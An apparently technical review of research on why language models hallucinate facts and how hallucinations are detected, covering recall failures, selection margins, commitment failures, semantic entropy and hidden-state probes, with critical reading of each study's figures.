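GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models in late 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first generate intermediate reasoning, which the paper calls thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages, but when answering immediately it recalled only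 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99% of the time but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. These results would look much like the reported ones, even if the passage made no difference. This is an extreme case, because real results on the same fact are not independent, but it shows why the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

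Other results are harder to explain in this way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions but only 74% on reversed ones. When the right answer appeared among four options, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions. The models could therefore recognise the reversed connection, even though they often failed to recall it. Thinking also let models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall immediately, compared with 5% to 20% of facts they had not encoded.

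These figures do not apply to facts in general. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training data, and Calderon and colleagues say that their results may not hold for other sources. Models may still fail on questions about private individuals such as Brenda Johnston mainly because they have not stored the answers.

### The right token and its strongest rival

When a model starts a wrong answer under greedy decoding, some other token has usually scored higher than the first token of the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, call the difference the selection margin:

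selection margin = score of the right answer's first token − score of its strongest rival

If Honolulu scores 11 and Chicago 13, the margin is −2 and the model writes "Chicago".

The first version of the paper mistakenly normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted every score calculated from it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the token with the highest calculated score matched the model's actual top token in only 16% of cases. In the corrected version, Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that models fall into two types according to how they fail.

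In the corrected experiments, researchers asked eight open models, with one to eight billion parameters, 500 factual questions each. The models each failed to rank the first token of the right answer highest on between 358 and 426 questions. The researchers then used three methods to test whether that token could be decoded from the middle layers. To count as decodable, it had to score higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces.

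| Reading method | Failures with a decodable right token |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Tuned reader, which first translates the hidden state into the final layer's format | 33.3% to 42.5% |
| Probe trained to pick out right answers | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| Same probe trained on random labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |
| All three methods agree (random-label probe excluded) | 9.8% to 16.0% |

Random guessing would rank the right token above its eight rivals 11% of the time, which is close to the result with random labels. All three methods did so more often than that, but their results often differed on which failures had a decodable answer. Whether the model can be said to contain the right answer therefore depends on the method used.

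Ruscio and Thompson also tested how much extra support the right token needed. They edited the final hidden state h along the direction u of that token's output vector:

edited h = h + (T − π)u

Here π is how far h already extends in that direction, and T is the typical value when the model answers correctly. The rival's score can also change, because its output vector may point partly the same way. In the example, the edit might raise Honolulu's score from 11 to 15 and Chicago's from 13 to 13.5, which would put Honolulu ahead. If the edit instead raised Chicago's score to 16, Honolulu would still be behind.

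Raising the right token's support put it first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Lowering the rival token's support instead worked in fewer than 8%. In Qwen3, a newer family of models, raising the right token's support worked in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

The edit does not show that the models knew these answers, because the researchers had to supply the right token, and a large enough push in its direction could make a model output almost any token. Among failures with similar margins, the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often when the logit lens could decode the right token, though the difference was not statistically clear in every model. If the models had been close to outputting the decodable answers, the edit should have worked more often on them.

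Most of the failed answers also stayed wrong when the researchers corrected the first token. With this edit applied during generation, the models began 82.7% to 92.5% of the failed answers with the right token but completed only 30.5% to 38.0% of them correctly. The edit affected only the first token, and a model can start with the right first name and still name the wrong person.

Models sometimes answered a question correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. These cases are better evidence that a model can fail to retrieve an answer it has stored, because the model produced the right answer itself in one of the runs. The researchers found 18 to 45 such cases per model. They took the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers in the successful run and copied it into the failed run. The model then favored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared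 with at most 12% when the copied state came from a different question.

### When several names split the probability

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, describe another way for a right answer to lose. In their example, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model gives these probabilities to possible first tokens:

| First token | Answer it could begin | Probability |
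|---|---|---|
| Mos | A rival, presumably "Moscow" | 0.312 |
| Saint | Saint Basil's Cathedral | 0.244 |
| C | Another accepted name for the cathedral | 0.131 |
| St | St. Basil's Cathedral | 0.115 |

The three tokens for the cathedral have a combined probability of 0.490, compared with 0.312 for "Mos". The paper gives a total of 0.501 for the cathedral, so other spellings presumably account for the rest. But greedy decoding selects the single most probable token, which is "Mos". This is similar to the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues describe, because the first token largely determines the answer.

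Yeom and colleagues gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned models, which are trained to respond to requests rather than just continue text. They counted a wrong answer as a commitment failure if the first tokens of all accepted names for the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of errors, and the share grew with model size. The last column below includes only commitment failures in which the model's first token matched no accepted name.

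| Model | Errors counted as commitment failures | Errors with a wrong first token as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% |

### How many of these errors involve knowledge?

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model begins with a token that fits the right answer and then continues differently. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, but the model may have been producing Adam Levine's name from the start, so the shared first name is not evidence that it had the economist's name available.

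Some of these cases may not be errors. Yeom and colleagues also give the example of a model that answers "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". But they counted any answer containing an accepted name as correct, which would include this one. The real cases could include right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names.

The stricter figure of 2.9% to 10.2% avoids most of this problem because it includes only answers that began with a wrong token. But some of the probability credited to the right answer may still belong to other names. "Saint" could begin "Saint Petersburg" as well as "Saint Basil's", and a token as short as "C" could begin many answers.

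Splitting probability among different names for the right answer also explains very few errors in large models. In most strict cases, the model gave a wrong answer more probability than the right one. The rival token alone was typically 1.45 times as probable as all forms of the right answer together in Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.65 times in Qwen2.5 72B. Combining the names before choosing would have corrected only 2.4% of the strict cases in Llama (about four of 3,000 questions) and 1.8% in Qwen (about two).

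The number of strict cases rises with model size, but less than the headline suggests. In Llama models, it rose from 84 out of 3,000 questions at 1 billion parameters to 170 at 70 billion. In Qwen models, it rose from 81 to 128, then fell to 114 in the largest model, which belongs to an older generation. Larger models also make fewer errors overall, so the same number of strict cases makes up a larger share of their errors.

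The paper contradicts itself about longer answers. The main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the point where the model wrote a wrong one, but an appendix on the same kind of experiment describes this probability as close to zero throughout. The claim that the right answer was usually available in longer answers therefore lacks reliable support.

### What instruction tuning changes

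Yeom and colleagues attribute the growth in commitment failures to instruction tuning, but their largest base models, which have not had this training, show nearly the same rates. The rate for Llama 3.1 70B is 40% before tuning and 47% after, and for Qwen2.5 72B it is 42% before and 41% after.

Tuning has a clearer effect on how much probability the winning token receives. In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size in the tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the Llama base models and the largest Qwen base model, it stayed at roughly 0.3. (The smaller Qwen base models are a poor comparison because they often began with a line break instead of an answer.)

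Yeom and colleagues argue that tuning makes models commit more firmly to both right and wrong answers. The tuned versions of the two largest models were more accurate, rising from 37.5% to 44.7% for Llama and from 34.3% to 36.4% for Qwen. But the probability of the generated text became a slightly worse guide to whether an answer was right, with AUROC falling from 0.745 to 0.719 for Llama and from 0.776 to 0.705 for Qwen.

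## Using disagreement among samples to spot invention

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers differ. This helps because a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, whereas a guess depends more on the random draw. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the capital of France as an example. A model that has learned it might answer Paris three times, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin.

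SelfCheckGPT is another such check, and it needs only a model's outputs. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model writes a main answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. The method then compares each sentence of the main answer with every sample, for example by estimating how likely the sample is to contradict the sentence.

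### From ten answers to one number

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting distinct strings would exaggerate the disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring variation in meaning. The method has four steps.

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1. (The researchers also take one answer at temperature 0.1, and this is the one they mark as right or wrong.)
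2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A second language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. Entailment in one direction is not enough: "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the ten answers instead.
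4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × ln p

Here p is the probability of a group, which the table estimates as the group's share of ten answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

| Sizes of the groups | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 | 1.03 |
| Ten groups of 1 | ln 10 | 2.30 |

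Ten different wordings of one answer therefore fall into one group and score 0, although the entropy over the wordings would be 2.30. The groups form a small outcome distribution. Grouping also combines different names for the same answer, which greedy decoding treats as competing options in a commitment failure.

### The results from 2024

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and at other times KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

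They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and maths problems. They withheld the source passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors when given the passages. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
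| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the other samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

These scores count every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch. Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. When LLaMA 2 sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated the model as uncertain, although the answers agreed.

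### Splitting a long answer into claims

Two biographies of the same person can agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating them one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because one version of a sentence may describe the person's family and the next may describe their profession.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 split each biography into separate claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. For each question, the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the six results. Checking 150 claims from 21 biographies took 2,700 extra answers. Forty-five of the claims were false, and the method detected them better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the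 claim.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version that needs no new questions. It takes 25 samples of the whole answer, groups them by whether they entail, contradict or are neutral towards a claim, and calculates the entropy across the three groups. But this entropy is 0 whether all 25 samples entail the claim or all contradict it.

### Which answers vary

Semantic entropy depends on how far a model's answers spread, and both recalled and guessed answers can be stable or unstable.

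| Case | Example | Likely samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled, true | Obama, Honolulu | The same city | Low |
| Recalled, false | Obama, Chicago | Chicago every time, or a mixture with Honolulu | Low or moderate |
| Guessed, true | Astrid Lindgren, Sweden | The same country, if the name suggests it strongly | Often low |
| Guessed, false | Brenda Johnston, Portland | Many cities | High |

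The method is best at separating firm recall of a true fact from an arbitrary false guess. It can't separate true recall from false recall when a single association dominates, and it can't tell recall from a confident heuristic. A correct guess among many possible answers also looks like an invention.

The mixed case is easier. With made-up probabilities of 0.71 for Honolulu, 0.26 for Chicago and 0.04 for Portland, the entropy is about 0.7 nats. That would signal that the question is risky, but the entropy would be the same whichever city the model gave.

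### Falsehoods that recur in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat the same false answer. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the wrong answer from greedy decoding. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting self-consistent errors.

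A score near or below 0.5 was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation, while some correct answers do vary. The frequency of these errors matters more than the score. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied but at least as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

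These errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Comparing answers from two unrelated models should therefore expose many errors that more samples from one model would not.

Agreement can be a poor sign of truth even without such selection. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that had the same meaning in every sample were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. A model that has learned a popular myth from its training text can repeat it as consistently as a fact.

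### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies errors by whether the model's parameters hold the fact and, separately, by how certain the model is of its answer.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with certainty even though it knows the right answer. They selected questions that the model answered correctly in one greedy run and five random samples, then asked the same questions after a new introduction. One introduction was written as a child asking for help with a school project, and the other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. If the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated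 right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above this threshold. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of one Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. When Simhi and colleagues used uncertainty to filter out errors, the filter based on how much the samples varied missed the most errors.

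These errors recurred more often than chance would predict. When confidence was measured by semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors on trivia questions overlapped by 16.7% between the two introductions, compared with 2.7% for randomly chosen errors. But Simhi and colleagues used introductions that provoke mistakes, so the figures don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. The second introduction also describes Bob, who answers, as the weaker student, who needs only two right answers out of four. The model may therefore have made some errors because it was playing a weak student, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku played a preschooler and said it didn't know a square root.

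Samples from one prompt can't reveal that another prompt would have produced the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by rephrasing questions and changing the instructions and sampling settings. They divided the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B into three kinds and measured how many of each kind seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. Some detectors compare samples, and others use hidden states or the wording of the answer. In the test reported here, one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know".

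| Kind of wrong answer | Share of wrong answers | Missed by the detectors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Some version of the question gets the right answer | 64% | 35.9% |
| No version does, but the model sometimes expresses doubt | 32% | 30.8% |
| No version does, and the model never expresses doubt | 4% | 50.4% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the detectors miss half of the errors. They call these errors confabulations, which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. But that row covers only 4% of wrong answers. Multiplying the two columns suggests that most of the missed errors, about 23% of all wrong answers, are in the first row. For those, asking the question another way may help more than drawing more samples.

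### Several right answers, or an unclear question

Answers can also vary because a question has more than one correct answer. If a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and picks each side half the time, its semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though every answer is correct.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes this question in a set of 539 triplets. Each triplet has a version with one right answer, a version with several, and a version too vague to answer. The paper scores methods on how well they rank answers by quality, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 across five models on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several.

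When the researchers mixed vague questions with the single-answer ones, the score was 0.444, but for the opposite reason. The models rarely asked what the user meant and instead repeated one interpretation, so their answers looked certain. A smaller test on the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only output-based methods, showed the same decline.

### Newer models and later training

The method also needs samples that can differ, and training on human preferences can make them more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a model trained this way. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The entropy is then 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5. Raising the temperature to 1.5 only reduced the share to 38%.

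The size of the effect depends on the grouping rule and the model. Liu's 40% comes from grouping answers by shared word pairs; grouping them by the similarity of their embeddings instead gave 79%. In Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned one. In Tulu-3, which was trained differently, it was only 0.5%, so developers can evidently tune a model without losing most of the variety in its answers.

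Other recent tests also give lower scores than the original 0.790. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached 0.595 and checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT reached 0.579, while a detector that combined 31 signals reached 0.825. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on 12 open models and found most of the established ones close to chance. It also found that a simple measure of text similarity could score almost perfectly on some popular benchmarks without using the model, so high scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence for any detector.

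When a model writes out its reasoning, comparing only the final answers can miss false steps. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example in which three of four final answers mention New York City but reach it by different and often false steps. A check of the final answers would find mostly agreement. Their method also compares the reasoning, and did better overall than semantic entropy in their tests. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that such detectors may still base their scores on cues in the final answer rather than on faults in the reasoning.

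### Predicting the disagreement from one hidden state

Sampling five to ten answers multiplies the compute needed for each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy statistically and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Kossen and colleagues train a semantic entropy probe, after which they no longer need to sample.

To train the linear probe, researchers record a hidden state while the model answers a question by greedy decoding. They then sample ten answers to the same question, calculate their semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Because the label depends only on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, nobody has to supply the right answers.

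The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95 across models and tasks. They did almost as well using the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of the answer. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, the model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had never been trained on questions with passages.

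On unfamiliar kinds of questions, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, by about 2 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, but they still did worse than sampling. Some of their success may come from recognising the type of question. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes scored very highly on the life-science questions because many were yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers. Because the probes learn to predict disagreement, they also learn to treat a falsehood that the model repeats in all ten samples as an example of certainty.

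## Whether hidden states mark truth or only recall

Researchers can train a probe on whether answers were right, rather than training it to predict disagreement. If hidden states mark truth, this probe should also catch repeated falsehoods. If they only reflect whether the model is recalling something, the probe may detect that "Portland" was a guess about Brenda Johnston but classify "Chicago" as correct for Obama's birthplace, because the model recalled it.

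### The claim that models mark their own falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell put the claim in the title of a 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's hidden states. A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues had searched for a truth direction without any labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe that treated the two consistently:

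P(statement is true) + P(negation is true) = 1

Truth satisfies this condition, but so do other properties, such as popular belief. People who believe a statement generally reject its negation, so a probe for popular belief could also pass. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that true and false statements separate along a single direction in several model families, and that a direction learned from one subject area also works in others.

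*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent version of the claim. Across nine models from five families, the difference between right and wrong answers occupied only three to eight dimensions of latent space. Comparing a hidden state with the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, about the same as a trained probe. Steering along the learned direction changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points, so the direction influences what the models answer.

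Neither result shows what the direction represents. In most question sets, the answers a model has learned are mostly right and its guesses are mostly wrong. A probe that detected only recall would therefore look like a good truth detector, and steering a model towards recall could reduce its errors. To tell whether the direction marks truth or recall, researchers need cases in which a model recalls something false.

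### The signal at the answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked which token's hidden state best predicts whether an answer is right. Earlier studies had mostly probed the end of the question or the end of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues let four models with seven or eight billion parameters answer freely. In a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word would change whether the reply is correct.

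The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, maths and a test of which person a pronoun refers to. The last row uses the lowest score among the answer's tokens instead of a probe.

| Where the probe reads | Trivia | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| End of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No probe | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

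The gain was smaller for the tuned Llama 3 8B on trivia, where moving from the end of the reply to the exact answer raised the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the score at the end of the question reflects the model's general ability to answer that question. It can't reflect the truth of an answer, because the model hasn't written one yet.

They then trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. To allow for signals that reverse between datasets, they reported whichever was larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. Most results were above 0.5, but this measure cannot fall below 0.5, so a slightly higher value is little evidence of a general truth signal. When they subtracted what the output scores alone could achieve, the probes rarely had any advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

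Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. The results also fit a more modest reading, in which each probe detects signs that a particular kind of processing went well. For factual questions, that processing would be recall.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating truth from recall. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. They then used a probe to identify each type from the hidden states of the greedy answer. Across the four models, it identified questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where at least half of the answers repeated the same mistake, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. The probe had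 to separate each type from all the others, so the low AUROC doesn't show which types it confused with repeated mistakes. Still, the probe was worst at identifying repeated mistakes, which are the errors most likely to come from a learned association.

### Correctness directions and the choice of test questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, offered a geometric reason why probes fail to transfer. From 50 example questions, they calculated:

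direction = average of [h(question + right answer) − average h(question + wrong answers)]

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the text, scaled to length 1. Among several answers, they chose the one whose hidden state extended furthest along this direction. They calculated separate directions for science questions, school subjects and TruthfulQA. In two of the three models compared, these directions were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. The direction from the science questions still transferred to related school subjects, but not to TruthfulQA. The angles don't obviously explain the transfer to school subjects.

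They also tried subtracting the hidden state for a question with no answer attached. The resulting direction was more consistent across examples but much worse at choosing the right answer. For Gemma-2-2B, it was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the direction above. It mostly encoded that the text contained an answer, right or wrong, so a direction can be consistent across examples without representing what the researchers were looking for.

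On TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions, choosing answers by the direction beat choosing them by the models' output probabilities by 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points. However, the direction comes from TruthfulQA examples, and true answers in that set often have a cautious or debunking tone. The direction may have captured that tone, so the gain doesn't establish that hidden states carry a truth signal where recall misleads the model.

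The older results also depend on which statements were tested. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, point out that much of the earlier evidence comes from artificial statements. They built more plausible true and false statements from tables of data, and others from models' own answers to questions. The earlier findings held only partly in the two open models they tested, and generalising to model-generated text remained difficult. Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues, in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that linear probes on a single layer learn surface patterns of wording instead of the reasoning behind an answer. They propose tracking how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

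### Splitting false answers by how the model produced them

Cheang and colleagues looked directly for answers that a model had recalled but that were false. They asked LLaMA-3-8B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata and used greedy decoding. Of its 12,293 answers, 3,506 were right and 8,787 were wrong. To measure how much a wrong answer depended on the person, they compared the output probabilities of the normal run, P, with those of a run with attention to the name blocked, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

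JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JS, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a model has only two possible answers. If blocking the name lowers the probability of its chosen answer from 0.9 to 0.1, JS is 0.53. If blocking it lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.4, JS is 0.007.

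The researchers called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated hallucinations, like "Chicago" for Obama, and 7,381 unassociated ones, like "Portland" for Brenda Johnston.

They then trained detectors to separate right answers from just one kind of error. The detectors that needed training used 1,000 examples of each class, and the tests used 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

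| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| The subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

All six methods detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Page views don't depend on the model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore largely be picking up how familiar the subject is, which known-entity features also track.

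The results also show how a high overall score can hide a weakness. For a fixed detector, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by their shares. Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA's mistakes. If one detector matched both figures in the top row, its overall AUROC would be:

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

This is close to the 0.90 that Cho and colleagues report, so a score that high doesn't show that a detector can catch recalled falsehoods. In practice, a single probe would probably score lower. When Cheang and colleagues trained on both kinds of error together, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

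### What the labels build in

Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those that depended little on the subject. Any probe that detects how much an answer depends on the subject will therefore separate many of these errors from right answers, whether or not the hidden states encode whether an answer is true.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to have a strong effect on right answers and associated errors, because they had used the same intervention to assign the labels. But they report the same pattern when they instead corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens or at the last token. The output changed a lot for right answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

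The reply is only partly convincing. The subject's hidden states can affect the answer only through attention, which the labelling procedure had blocked, so corrupting them is hardly an independent test. Corrupting the last token's hidden state is a better test.

This objection applies less to the comparison between associated errors and right answers. The labelling selected errors that depend on the subject about as much as right answers do, or more, but it did not hide any separate mark of truth. If the hidden states contained a clear mark, a probe trained on 2,000 examples should have found it, but the best AUROC was 0.69. Even that score may not reflect truth, because the probe could gain some of its advantage by detecting unusually strong dependence on the subject. Many right answers must have a divergence below the average for right answers, while no associated error does.

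The study is also limited because all four relations concern people, both models are small by current standards, and the prompts call for short completions. Its last-token analysis examines the end of the prompt, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. A probe placed there might do better on associated errors, but Orgad and colleagues' own probes, which used hidden states from the written answers, also did poorly at identifying repeated mistakes.

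### Training a model to decline

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to decline to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. They trained LLaMA on 1,000 prompts that had led to errors, replacing the wrong answers with refusals, and on 1,000 prompts that kept their correct answers.

After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new prompts of that kind. It declined only 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of prompts it used to answer correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it declined just 33% of new examples of that kind.

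They explain the difference by how similar the hidden states are. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the last-token states of two unassociated errors was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for associated errors and for right answers. When little information arrives from the subject, the shared wording of the prompt dominates the hidden state, so the model can learn one response to all such states. Associated errors don't share a pattern like this because each hidden state contains information about a different person.

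Popular subjects produce more associated errors. The researchers divided people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Answers about | Right | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least-viewed people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| The most-viewed people | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors could be a substantial share of the mistakes users encounter if users mostly ask about well-known subjects. On these figures, such errors would still be a minority, since they make up 29% of errors (14 of every 48) even for the most-viewed people.

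### Reading another model's hidden states

If a model's hidden states mark its own falsehoods, they should predict its mistakes better than other models' hidden states do. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by using hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. They trained one probe on the target model's own state and others on the states of other models given the same question. The target models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

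On the full factual tests, only Gemma's own states had an advantage, about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's states were also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they may simply encode questions better. For maths, no model's own states had an advantage.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Llama's states could predict Qwen's success by predicting Llama's. The researchers suspected that this agreement made the results misleading. To remove its effect, they tested the same probes, unchanged, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

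A model's own states then had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but still had none in maths. The advantage on factual datasets was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as we would expect if it came from the model recalling facts.

Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, but this isn't a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

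share = (own AUROC − other AUROC) ÷ (1 − other AUROC)

For Llama on the trivia questions, an advantage of 0.018 was 3.5% of that distance. The other model's probe must therefore have scored about 0.49 and Llama's own about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. By the same calculation, the own-state scores for all nine combinations were roughly 0.50 to 0.57. These are averages over the layers, and some single layers did better. In a comparison of the best layers, the largest advantage was 0.08.

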